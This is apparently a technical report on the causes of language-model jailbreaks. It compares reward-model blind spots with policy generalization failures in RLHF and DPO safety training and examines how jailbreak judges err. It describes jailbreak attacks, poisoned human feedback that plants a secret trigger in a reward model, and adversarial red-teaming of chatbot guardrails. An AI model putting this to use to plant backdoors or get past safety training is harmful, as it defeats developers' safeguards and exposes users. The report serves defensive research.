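# Reward model blind spots and policy generalization failures as causes of jailbreaks

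## How models are trained to refuse, and the two suspected causes of a jailbreak

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, after which it can write fluently about almost anything, including things its developers don't want it to write about. Later training shapes how the model answers people, and one part of it, safety training, is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model give a harmful answer it would refuse if someone asked plainly. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who wants an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model refuses, and so submits an altered prompt P′. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023 from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their attacks worked on more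 than 96% of the harmful prompts, and on every prompt in a set drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output).

Safety training commonly involves two models. The policy is the language model that answers users. The reward model scores answers to prompts, and training pushes the policy towards answers that score well. When a jailbreak works, either model could be the cause. The reward model may have given high scores to that sort of harmful answer during training, so the policy learned to produce it. Or the scores may have been sound, but the policy's refusals did not generalize to a new kind of prompt.

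### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This report concerns the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a further-trained GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors supplied sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

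Models learn to refuse from comparisons between pairs of answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's assistant and marked the more harmful of two candidate answers at each turn. The reward model learned to score the less harmful answer higher. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) instead used a language model to label the harmlessness comparisons according to written rules.

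These labels are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the best accuracy of reward models on comparisons held out from training at 60 to 75%. It is therefore not unusual for a reward model to rank a pair wrongly, but that range includes close calls, so it is a poor guide to how often reward models err on flagrant harm.

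The fitting itself uses a pairwise loss, a number that training tries to make small. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score, where $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable weights. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the formula treats the result as the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. If both answers score the same, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points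 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Add 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt and the loss does not move. A raw score of −3 therefore means little by itself, and a comparison of scores across different prompts means little either. To find out whether a reward model penalizes a harmful answer, one needs a safe reference answer to the same prompt, such as a refusal, and then a subtraction:

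$$\text{reward gap} = r_\phi(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - r_\phi(x, y_{\text{harmful}})$$

A positive gap means the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. A blind spot is a class of prompts and answers on which the gap is negative.

### From a score to a policy

With the reward model fixed, training turns to the policy. The standard objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

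The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training now adjusts. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to those prompts.

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures this drift as the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to get a higher score. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate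 only on text like the text it was fitted to.

Both terms are computed on the prompts in $\mathcal{P}$ and the answers that the policy produces. The objective does not directly constrain the policy on prompts outside that set, so its behavior there depends on how its training generalizes. Much therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which the training prompts and sampled answers include the kind that a jailbreak relies on.

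Developers do try to widen the coverage of training prompts. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained a reward model specifically for safety and reused the adversarial prompts from its preference data when sampling answers in the reinforcement learning stage. Filtering can narrow the coverage again, however. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety-training experiment in which the small model Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and adversarial requests. Researchers then dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because such prompts give the algorithm no contrast to learn from. But the filter also removed the prompts on which the model failed all eight times. It left 13,700 samples for the mode in which the model reasons before answering and 6,700 for the mode in which it doesn't.

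### Why the two models can disagree

The reward model is normally used only during training. The company deploys the policy, and the reward model doesn't score the policy's answers to users, so a jailbreak only has to get past the policy.

Reward models are sometimes used at run time too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one version of the assistant that crowdworkers talked to usually generated 16 candidate answers and used the reward model to choose among them. Many companies also filter inputs and outputs, which Wei and colleagues treat as a line of defence separate from training. But a safety classifier can serve as either a filter or a reward model. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), for example, uses Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe content, as the reward model.

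Even in training, the two models have different tasks. The reward model reads a finished answer, in which the harm is explicit, while the policy has to start its answer from the prompt alone. The difference is greater in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, where the classifier is given the answer and the plain version of the harmful request, without the jailbreak's disguise. The networks may also differ in size. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. Lambert and Calandra call the reward model, the policy and the tests later run on the policy "numerically decoupled", meaning that progress on one need not show up in the others.

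We can sort the possibilities by asking whether the policy gives the harmful answer and whether the reward model scores that answer below a safe one. Suppose a bookshop's assistant has a single rule, never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The "harmful" answer is a spoiler, and the safe reference answer is a polite refusal.

| | Reward model scores the spoiler below the refusal | Reward model scores the spoiler above the refusal |
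|---|---|---|
| **Policy refuses** | No failure. A customer asks who did it and the assistant declines. | Blind spot without a jailbreak. Labellers favoured essays on plot structure, so an essay that names the murderer scores well. The assistant declines to write it anyway. |
| **Policy gives the spoiler** | Policy generalization failure. A customer asks for the name as a riddle in Latin, a form absent from the training prompts. The assistant obliges, although the reward model would score the riddle below a refusal. | Joint failure. A customer asks for the essay on plot structure and the assistant writes it, murderer included. |

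Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, deliberately produced something close to the top right cell. They simulated a malicious labeller who marks the harmful answer as the better one whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%. To pass the fault on to policies of up to 13 billion parameters, they generally had to corrupt about 5%, though less was enough when they trained for longer or limited the attack to one narrow topic. A reward model can therefore be badly wrong about a class of answers while the policy trained on it still refuses.

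The cells record what each model does with a given prompt, but not why. When both models fail, the reward model's blind spot may concern prompts that never came up in training, in which case the policy cannot have learned the behaviour from it.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, to train the policy directly on the comparisons. Because the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model's score. In the pairwise loss, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ replaces $r_\phi(x,y)$. This implicit reward is high for answers that training has made more likely and low for answers that training has made less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points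 out that the reference model in the formula serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, so no reinforcement learning stage is needed.

For a DPO model, the suspicion falls on the preference data instead of the reward model, since human or machine labellers may have favoured harmful answers of this kind. The policy can also be at fault, because the answer with the higher implicit reward is not always the one the model is most likely to give. Suppose the reference model complied with some odd request 90% of the time and refused 10% of the time, and DPO shifted this to 60% and 40%. Refusal is now four times as likely as before and compliance a third less likely, so the implicit reward ranks refusal higher, even though the model still complies more often than it refuses. Lambert and Calandra conclude that DPO narrows the gap between reward and policy by linking their training, but also introduces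 new mismatches.

A researcher can score a DPO model's jailbreak answers with an outside reward model. This may show that the harm was recognizable, but it cannot show what went wrong in training, because the outside model was not used there.

### An older distinction, and what hangs on it

The distinction between a faulty reward and a faulty policy predates the study of jailbreaks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates it as goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what the designers want, and goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that looks right in training but proves wrong afterwards. The standard example of misgeneralization is a game-playing agent rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. In training, reaching the coin nearly always coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for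 the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that this can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to a jailbreak. An agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too and received repeated penalties. The scoring was correct throughout, as in the bottom left cell of the table.

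Shah and colleagues also considered a language model, InstructGPT, but could not decide which cause explained its behavior. It had answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. They guessed that harmful questions were rare in its training, so being informative had matched the intended goal there. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and the labellers may have preferred such answers. One of InstructGPT's authors thought the labels on these questions were probably mixed. Without the training comparisons, the answer is consistent with either cause.

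The old terms do not correspond exactly to the new ones, because a reward model is itself a trained network. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a reward model can generalize badly even from correctly labelled data, so a blind spot may come from wrong labels or from poor generalization of correct ones. The survey classifies jailbreaks as a policy problem because a policy trained on a perfect reward can still fail against an adversary. This shows that the policy can be at fault, but not how often it is. One of the two explanations Wei and colleagues give, "mismatched generalization", also points to the policy. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model can follow requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. Their other explanation, "competing objectives", is harder to classify,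 because it concerns prompts that set the training to follow instructions against the training to refuse, and the balance between those depends partly on what the reward favoured.

The repair depends on which fault caused the jailbreak. If the reward model has a blind spot, developers need new preference comparisons in which the harmful answer loses, and they then have to refit the reward model and train the policy again. If the policy failed to generalize, they need new training prompts like those that produced the jailbreak, and the existing reward model can score the answers without new human labels. Shah and colleagues likewise recommend more varied training situations, though they concede that nobody can anticipate all the variety of deployment. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) names three of the table's four cells and assigns each its own repair. If developers mistook a blind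 spot for a generalization failure, the faulty reward model would score the answers to the new prompts, and training would reinforce the harmful behaviour. After the opposite mistake, new comparisons would do little because the policy would still not be trained on the relevant prompts.

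## What the reward model's score on a jailbreak output can show

The most direct way to look for the cause of a jailbreak is to score the harmful answer with the reward model. A low score suggests a fault in the policy and a high score suggests one in the reward model, but the score alone cannot support either conclusion. The researcher also has to know how a safe answer would have scored, whether the test uses the same prompt and the same reward as training did, and whether answers of this kind came up in training.

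### Why a low score is not enough

Suppose a harmful answer scores −1.2 and a refusal of the same prompt scores −1.8. The reward model has a blind spot here, even though both scores are negative, because the reward gap is −1.8 − (−1.2) = −0.6. In the pairwise formula, a 0.6-point lead corresponds to a 65% chance that a labeller prefers the harmful answer. Training on this prompt would push the policy towards compliance.

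Some scoring models give zero a meaning, but a single score from them can still mislead. The training method Safe-RLHF, for example, uses a separate cost model for harm, in which a positive score means unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) points out that this model learns from both safety labels on single answers and comparisons between pairs of answers. Five answers to a prompt yield five labels but ten possible comparisons, and the imbalance grows as answers are added. The comparisons can outweigh the labels, and a harmless answer then gets an unsafe score because it was ranked below a safer one. The cost model also reacts to keywords. It gave 0.70, an unsafe score, to a reply that refused to help a user get sensitive information out of government databases and called the idea "dangerous and unethical". A harmful answer without such words could have scored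 as safer than the refusal.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI generated four answers to each prompt that called for a firm refusal: an ideal refusal, two faulty refusals (judgmental ones, for example) and an answer with the disallowed content. They then subtracted the ideal refusal's score from each of the other three scores, which gives the reward gap with its sign reversed. The scores from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did not separate the ideal refusal from the disallowed content. When the researchers added a second reward based on explicit rules, such as whether the answer contains an apology or disallowed material, the ideal refusal scored highest. With their largest grading model, a worse answer outscored the ideal refusal in only 0.28% of comparisons on held-out prompts.

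The comparison also depends on which safe answer is used as the reference. A harmful answer might score lower than an ideal refusal but higher than a preachy one. Training raises or lowers the probability of answers that the policy produces, so the fairest reference is a refusal that the policy was likely to give during training. If all its refusals were preachy, comparing against a researcher's polished refusal would overstate the reward advantage that refusing had then.

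### The prompt, the version and the other rewards

A reward model scores a prompt and an answer together, so the researcher has to choose whether to supply the full jailbreak or the plain request behind it. This choice can change which answer scores higher. In the bookshop example, a customer asks for an essay on plot structure and the assistant's essay names the murderer. With the customer's actual prompt, the essay might score 2.0 and a refusal 0.5, because the essay answers the question well. With the plain request "who did it?", the same essay might score −1.0 and the refusal 1.5. The refusal's score minus the essay's is −1.5 in the first case and +2.5 in the second.

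Scoring the answers with the plain request shows whether the reward model can rank them correctly without the disguise. To find out what training would have rewarded, the researcher needs to score them with the same form of the prompt that was used in training, which is normally the full prompt, including the disguise.

By contrast, the judge that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded is usually given the plain request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of jailbreak testing in which the judge assesses the response against the original harmful prompt, before the attack altered it. A judge and a reward model can therefore disagree about an answer simply because only one of them was given the altered prompt.

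Another source of error is that developers revise their reward models, so the one a researcher can test today may not be the one that trained the policy. Mu and colleagues encountered the opposite problem to a jailbreak when their first reward model trained with human safety data produced a policy that refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the training data for safe requests had included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers added more low-ranked refusals to the data and trained a corrected reward model. If someone had used the corrected model to score the first policy's needless refusals, they would probably have found low scores and blamed the policy, even though the first reward model was at fault. A test of jailbreak outputs can go wrong in the same way, especially if developers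 have since updated the reward model with jailbreaks like the one being tested.

An unrelated reward model gives even weaker evidence. *Saffron-1* (2025) used a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, to steer Llama 3 8B's answers during generation. When an attack supplied the opening words of the answer, this steering cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 41%. The classifier can evidently tell many harmful continuations from safer ones, but Llama 3 wasn't trained on its scores.

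Finally, the policy may have learned from several rewards at once. Safe-RLHF trains the policy to raise

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - d\big)$$

where $r$ is a helpfulness score, $c$ is the cost model's harm score, $d$ is the level of harm that the developers allow, and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. Subtracting the harmful answer's total from the safe answer's gives the gap that training acts on:

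$$\text{total gap} = \big[r(x,y_{\text{safe}}) - r(x,y_{\text{harmful}})\big] + \lambda\,\big[c(x,y_{\text{harmful}}) - c(x,y_{\text{safe}})\big]$$

The allowance $d$ cancels out. If the harmful answer scores 3 points higher than the refusal on helpfulness, and the cost model correctly scores it 2 points higher on harm, the total gap is −3 + 2λ, which is negative whenever λ is below 1.5. So the cost model can rank the two answers correctly while the total reward is higher for compliance. Safe-RLHF also adjusts λ during training, so the sign of the gap can change between stages even if both scoring models stay the same.

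The opposite error is also possible. A researcher who tested only the helpfulness reward model in Mu and colleagues' system would find a blind spot that the rule-based reward already covers. In both systems, the researcher has to test the total reward.

### From the sign of the gap to a cause

Even a gap measured with the right prompt, version and total reward doesn't settle the cause. What follows from it depends on coverage.

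| | Training included prompts of this kind | Training did not include them |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive gap** | The reward counted against compliance whenever the policy sampled it, but the policy still complies. | The correct score never reached the policy, which had to generalize from other prompts and failed. |
| **Negative gap** | The reward favoured compliance. The reward model is a likely cause. | The reward model is wrong, but the policy cannot have learned to comply from its scores on these prompts. |

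Both cells in the top row are policy generalization failures, but they need different remedies. Training on more prompts of the same kind might fix the failure in the right cell. In the left cell, the policy has already trained on such prompts, so the developer would have to find out why that training did not work. Telling the two apart requires training records that show which prompts came up, which answers the policy gave and how those answers scored. Outside researchers rarely have these records.

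The unsafe answers in Mu and colleagues' results could come from errors in the reward as well as from an imperfect policy. The policy trained on their combined reward gave unsafe answers to between 4 and 5% of 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of user conversations, depending on the automated grader. The reward almost always ranked the ideal refusal highest, but its 0.28% error rate was measured on answers that the researchers generated to order. The policy's own unsafe answers may be harder to score. Training also makes low-scoring answers rarer, so on the kinds of prompt it covers, the unsafe answers that remain are more likely than average to be ones that the reward model scores too high. Its error rate on those answers could be many times 0.28%.

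In the same experiments, a reward model's failure to rank answers correctly does not prove that it caused the harm. The policy trained on helpfulness alone gave disallowed content in about 31% of its answers to the WildChat requests, according to the rule-based grader. Its reward model did not separate refusals from disallowed content, so many of these cases would count as joint failures. But the policy's training prompts contained no unsafe requests, so the reward model never directly rewarded the policy for complying with one. The reward model may still have contributed indirectly, if rewards for helpfulness on ordinary prompts made the policy more willing to comply with harmful ones. The compliance could also have come from pretraining or from the imitation stage before reinforcement learning.

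The remaining 69% of answers are just as hard to attribute to the reward model. Although the reward model did not favor refusals, reinforcement learning with it made the policy somewhat safer. Mu and colleagues guess that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness, and that politeness tends to go with safety. To show that a blind spot caused a jailbreak, a developer would have to correct the reward, retrain the policy and see whether it refuses.

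### Estimating the share of policy failures

A developer who has dealt with these problems could estimate what share of jailbreaks are policy failures. They would collect many successful jailbreaks, score each output and a safe reference answer with the reward model used to train the policy, and count how often the safe answer scores higher. No published research paper seems to report such a count. ARES, by Liang and colleagues, sorts failures by type but gives no count for each type. A developer may have included a count in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model's release, or in another company document.

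This example therefore uses invented numbers to show how much the judge's errors can change the answer. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 outputs as harmful, and the reward model penalizes 800 of them by scoring them below a safe reference answer.

| | Outputs | Penalized by the reward model | Share penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs the judge flagged | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| False flags, to subtract | 100 | 30 | 30% |
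| True jailbreaks among the flags | 900 | 770 | 86% |
| Jailbreaks the judge missed, to add | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All true jailbreaks | 1,100 | 810 | 74% |

Removing the 100 false flags raises the share from 80% to 86% because the reward model penalized only 30 of those outputs, as one might expect if most of them were harmless. If it had penalized all 100, removing them would have lowered the share to 78%.

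Adding the jailbreaks that the judge missed then lowers the estimate to 74%. Here too, the number of judge errors matters less than how the reward model scores them. If the reward model had penalized the missed jailbreaks at the same 86% rate as the others, the estimate would not have changed. It falls because the judge and the reward model tend to fail on the same outputs. In this example, the reward model fails on 290 true jailbreaks, and the judge never flagged 160 of them. A developer who looks only at flagged outputs would miss more than half of the reward model's failures and blame the policy too much.

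In the extreme case, the judge and the reward model are the same classifier. It penalizes every output it flags as harmful, and outputs it classifies as safe are never counted as jailbreaks. The test would then attribute nearly every jailbreak to the policy, regardless of the actual cause. This is a practical risk because other researchers use Llama Guard 3, the reward model in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, as a judge.

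### How often judges raise false flags

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from an ideal criterion of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Experiments report the judge's verdicts, but people use them to draw conclusions about success by the ideal criterion. Several studies from 2026 compared the two by having people check the responses that automated judges had flagged. False flags were far more common than the 10% in the worked example.

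In the audit behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers prompted four open models in five ways, one of which was simply to ask for the harmful content. They kept outputs that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, and people labelled 6,642 of them. The labellers saw the plain request and the answer, and counted anything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. They found 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, so 78% of the flags were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but it also reports that the most harmless grade was the most common, which fits the counts.)

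With that many false flags, the direct test shows almost nothing about what share of jailbreaks are policy failures. Of 1,000 flagged outputs, about 220 would be true jailbreaks. If the reward model penalized 800 of the 1,000, it might have penalized as few as 20 of the true jailbreaks or all 220, so the share could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

A false flag rate of 78% is probably not typical. One attack tried each request up to 10,000 times, and the judge could make a mistake each time. When the success rates were scaled by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct), this attack went from the most successful in one comparison to the least. A developer would need to measure the false flag rate separately for each attack and each target model before applying the correction in the table.

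Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, found a similar pattern with older models. They ran five attacks on four models, using 200 harmful requests, and five graduate students decided by majority vote whether each attack had worked. Across all combinations of attack and model, the average success rate was 39% according to a judge based on GPT-4 and 11% according to the students. Even if the judge correctly identified every real success, at least seven in ten of the attacks it counted as successes had failed.

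However, their definition of success required an answer to be detailed, correct and usable, so vague or mistaken instructions counted as failures. That makes sense for measuring danger, but it is too narrow for finding the cause of a jailbreak, because a policy that complies but gets the facts wrong has still failed to refuse. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted such answers as harmful, so their standard is better suited to finding the cause.

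False flags also occur with much newer judges. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacking model at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to get past the guardrails of financial-services chatbots. For some of the attack goals, the judge was Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the policy under attack, and any score below 0.25 counted as a break. The attacker's reward was one minus this score, so a false break both distorted the statistics and rewarded the attacker for something that had not worked.

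The researchers picked out 274 breaks the judge had credited even though its written rationale suggested that the reply did something undesirable but unrelated to the attack's goal. In the paper's example, the goal is a chocolate-cake recipe, and the reply gives out someone's email address and phone number instead. One author reviewed all 274 cases and confirmed that none achieved its goal. Because the researchers chose cases that looked suspicious, the count shows that the judge makes this error but not how often. The attacks also differed from ordinary jailbreaks because they targeted a company's rules for its chatbot.

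They then gave the 274 cases to Jev, a model designed for this kind of decision, which rejected 223 of them. Some of that success comes from Jev being stricter in general. In the wider collection of recorded attacks, it also rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited. Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus on 53% of replies at first and on 92% after training on Opus's labels. This agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model trained on a judge's labels can also learn the judge's mistakes. Reward models trained on a language model's labels, as in *Constitutional AI*, can have the same problem. If that language model or a similar one later judges the jailbreaks, it may well share the reward model's blind spots.

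### Missed jailbreaks and shared errors

There is much less evidence on the jailbreaks that judges miss, mainly because most attempts fail, and people would have to read a great many refusals to find a few harmful answers that the judge had not flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for flagged outputs for this reason, so its audit cannot show how many jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed.

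The figures in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* do give a lower bound on the share of successful jailbreaks that one judge missed. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 2% of the outputs on average, and the students counted 11% as successful jailbreaks, so the tool must have missed at least four-fifths of the successful ones. In the worked example, the judge missed only 200 of 1,100, or 18%.

How much a miss distorts the estimate depends on whether the reward model makes the same mistake. Nobody seems to have measured this for a judge and the reward model that trained the policy, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with each other. One judge was right 54% of the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, but only 17% of the time on the outputs that the other three all got wrong. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still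 mostly wrong. The set contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which made it unusually difficult, so the low accuracy does not apply to judges in general. The overlap in their errors is more informative, because a judge whose errors were independent would have been right about as often whether or not the others had failed.

Judges can also give very different results for the same policy. Mu and colleagues ran three automated graders on the helpfulness-only policy's answers to the WildChat requests, and the graders rated 31%, 26% and 14% of the answers unsafe. One grader used the same rule-based checks that had supplied the reward for their main policy, and Mu and colleagues acknowledged that its errors might be correlated with errors in that reward.

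Adding more automated judges is therefore a poor remedy, since they may all miss the same outputs. To correct the estimate, a developer needs people to label some of the outputs that no judge flagged. Outputs that the reward model scored above a safe reference answer are the most useful to check, because any jailbreak among them is a reward model failure that the direct test would have missed.

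## How a policy can comply although the reward is right

If a developer scores a jailbreak output with the full prompt and the reward used in training, and finds a positive gap, then the reward favoured refusing even though the policy complied. The training objective may allow compliance even when the reward ranks refusal first. Otherwise, the problem is in what the policy learned. Training may have lacked the relevant prompts or answers, stopped well short of its target, or taught the policy to refuse only in the opening words of its answers.

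### What perfect training would produce

The KL-penalized objective pays the policy for high scores and charges it for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that balances the two exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof. Fix a prompt and differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of one answer, adding a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum the result is zero:

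$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Because $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the same for every answer, $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ must equal $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the solution above. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. In these terms, a jailbreak can succeed when the prior is strong enough to outweigh correct evidence.

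To see when that happens, divide the solution for the harmful answer by the solution for the safe one. $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}\right)$$

So the odds of compliance over refusal are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the gap and $\beta$. If we assume for simplicity that all compliant answers score the same and all refusals score the same, a gap of 2 and a $\beta$ of 0.25 give a factor of exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

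| | Plain request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's odds of compliance | 4 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Reward gap | 2 | 2 |
| Odds of compliance after perfect training | 0.0013 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Chance of compliance | 0.13% | 77% |

The reward model correctly scores refusal 2 points above compliance for both prompts. But the jailbreak makes refusal so unlikely under the reference model that this gap cannot reverse the odds. Refusal becomes more likely than compliance only when the gap exceeds $\beta$ times the logarithm of the reference model's odds of complying, which is 0.35 for the plain request and 2.3 for the jailbreak. Reducing compliance with the jailbreak to 0.13% would take a gap of almost 4.

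The odds in the table are invented, but a prompt can move a real model's odds a long way. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that refused all 100 plain harmful requests when they generated the most likely answer. The researchers then followed each model's likely alternatives for a few tokens (words or pieces of words) and had another model judge which branches were harmful. For plain requests, harmful branches made up between 0.2% and 21% of the probability across the four models. With the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates, the figure rose to 14% for Llama-3.1-8B and to between 78% and 91% for the other three. A few tokens are not much to judge harm from, but the measure predicted how often full answers were harmful, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73. Because these were trained policies, the shift could reflect either the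 reference odds or a failure of refusals to generalize.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) tested the reference model's role more directly. They point out that the KL penalty leaves some probability on every harmful answer the reference model could give, even after perfect training. That probability could be one in a billion, so their experiment is more informative than this argument alone. They trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a modified version, in which the reference model received each harmful prompt preceded by a sentence asking for an ethical answer. This should lower the reference model's odds of complying without changing the preference comparisons.

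On the HarmBench test set, the average success rate across ten kinds of attack and the plain request was 44.5% before preference training, 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% after the modified version. The modified version did better against every attack. On AdvBench, it cut the average from 28.4% to 20.9%. Safety got worse when Su and colleagues added the sentence to harmless prompts as well, so the benefit came from changing the reference on harmful prompts specifically. The reference model evidently matters, but most of the successful attacks on HarmBench still worked. Either the extra sentence changed the reference odds only slightly, or much of the problem has another cause.

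### When the gap is too small

In the 77% example, the reward gap has the right sign but is too small to produce a refusal. Whether this is a reward failure or a policy failure depends partly on definition. If only the sign counts, it is a policy generalization failure, but that label fits badly because the policy behaves exactly as the objective specifies and nothing has failed to generalize.

There is a good case for blaming the reward model if the gap understates what people prefer. In the pairwise formula, a gap of 2 means that 88% of labellers would choose the refusal. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the ideal solution in terms of this share, $\alpha$. In the notation used here, the reference odds of compliance are multiplied by

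$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 99% of labellers would choose the refusal, the gap should be 4.6, and perfect training would cut compliance with the jailbreak to 0.01%. A reward model that gives a gap of 2 is then seriously wrong, even though it ranks the answers correctly. Noisy labels could cause this, since careless mistakes make a clear preference look weaker.

But suppose labellers really are split 88 to 12, perhaps because the request is borderline. The reward model is then accurate, and the policy complies because of how the objective weighs reward against staying close to the reference model. Halving $\beta$ to 0.125 would reduce compliance from 77% to 0.11% with the reward unchanged.

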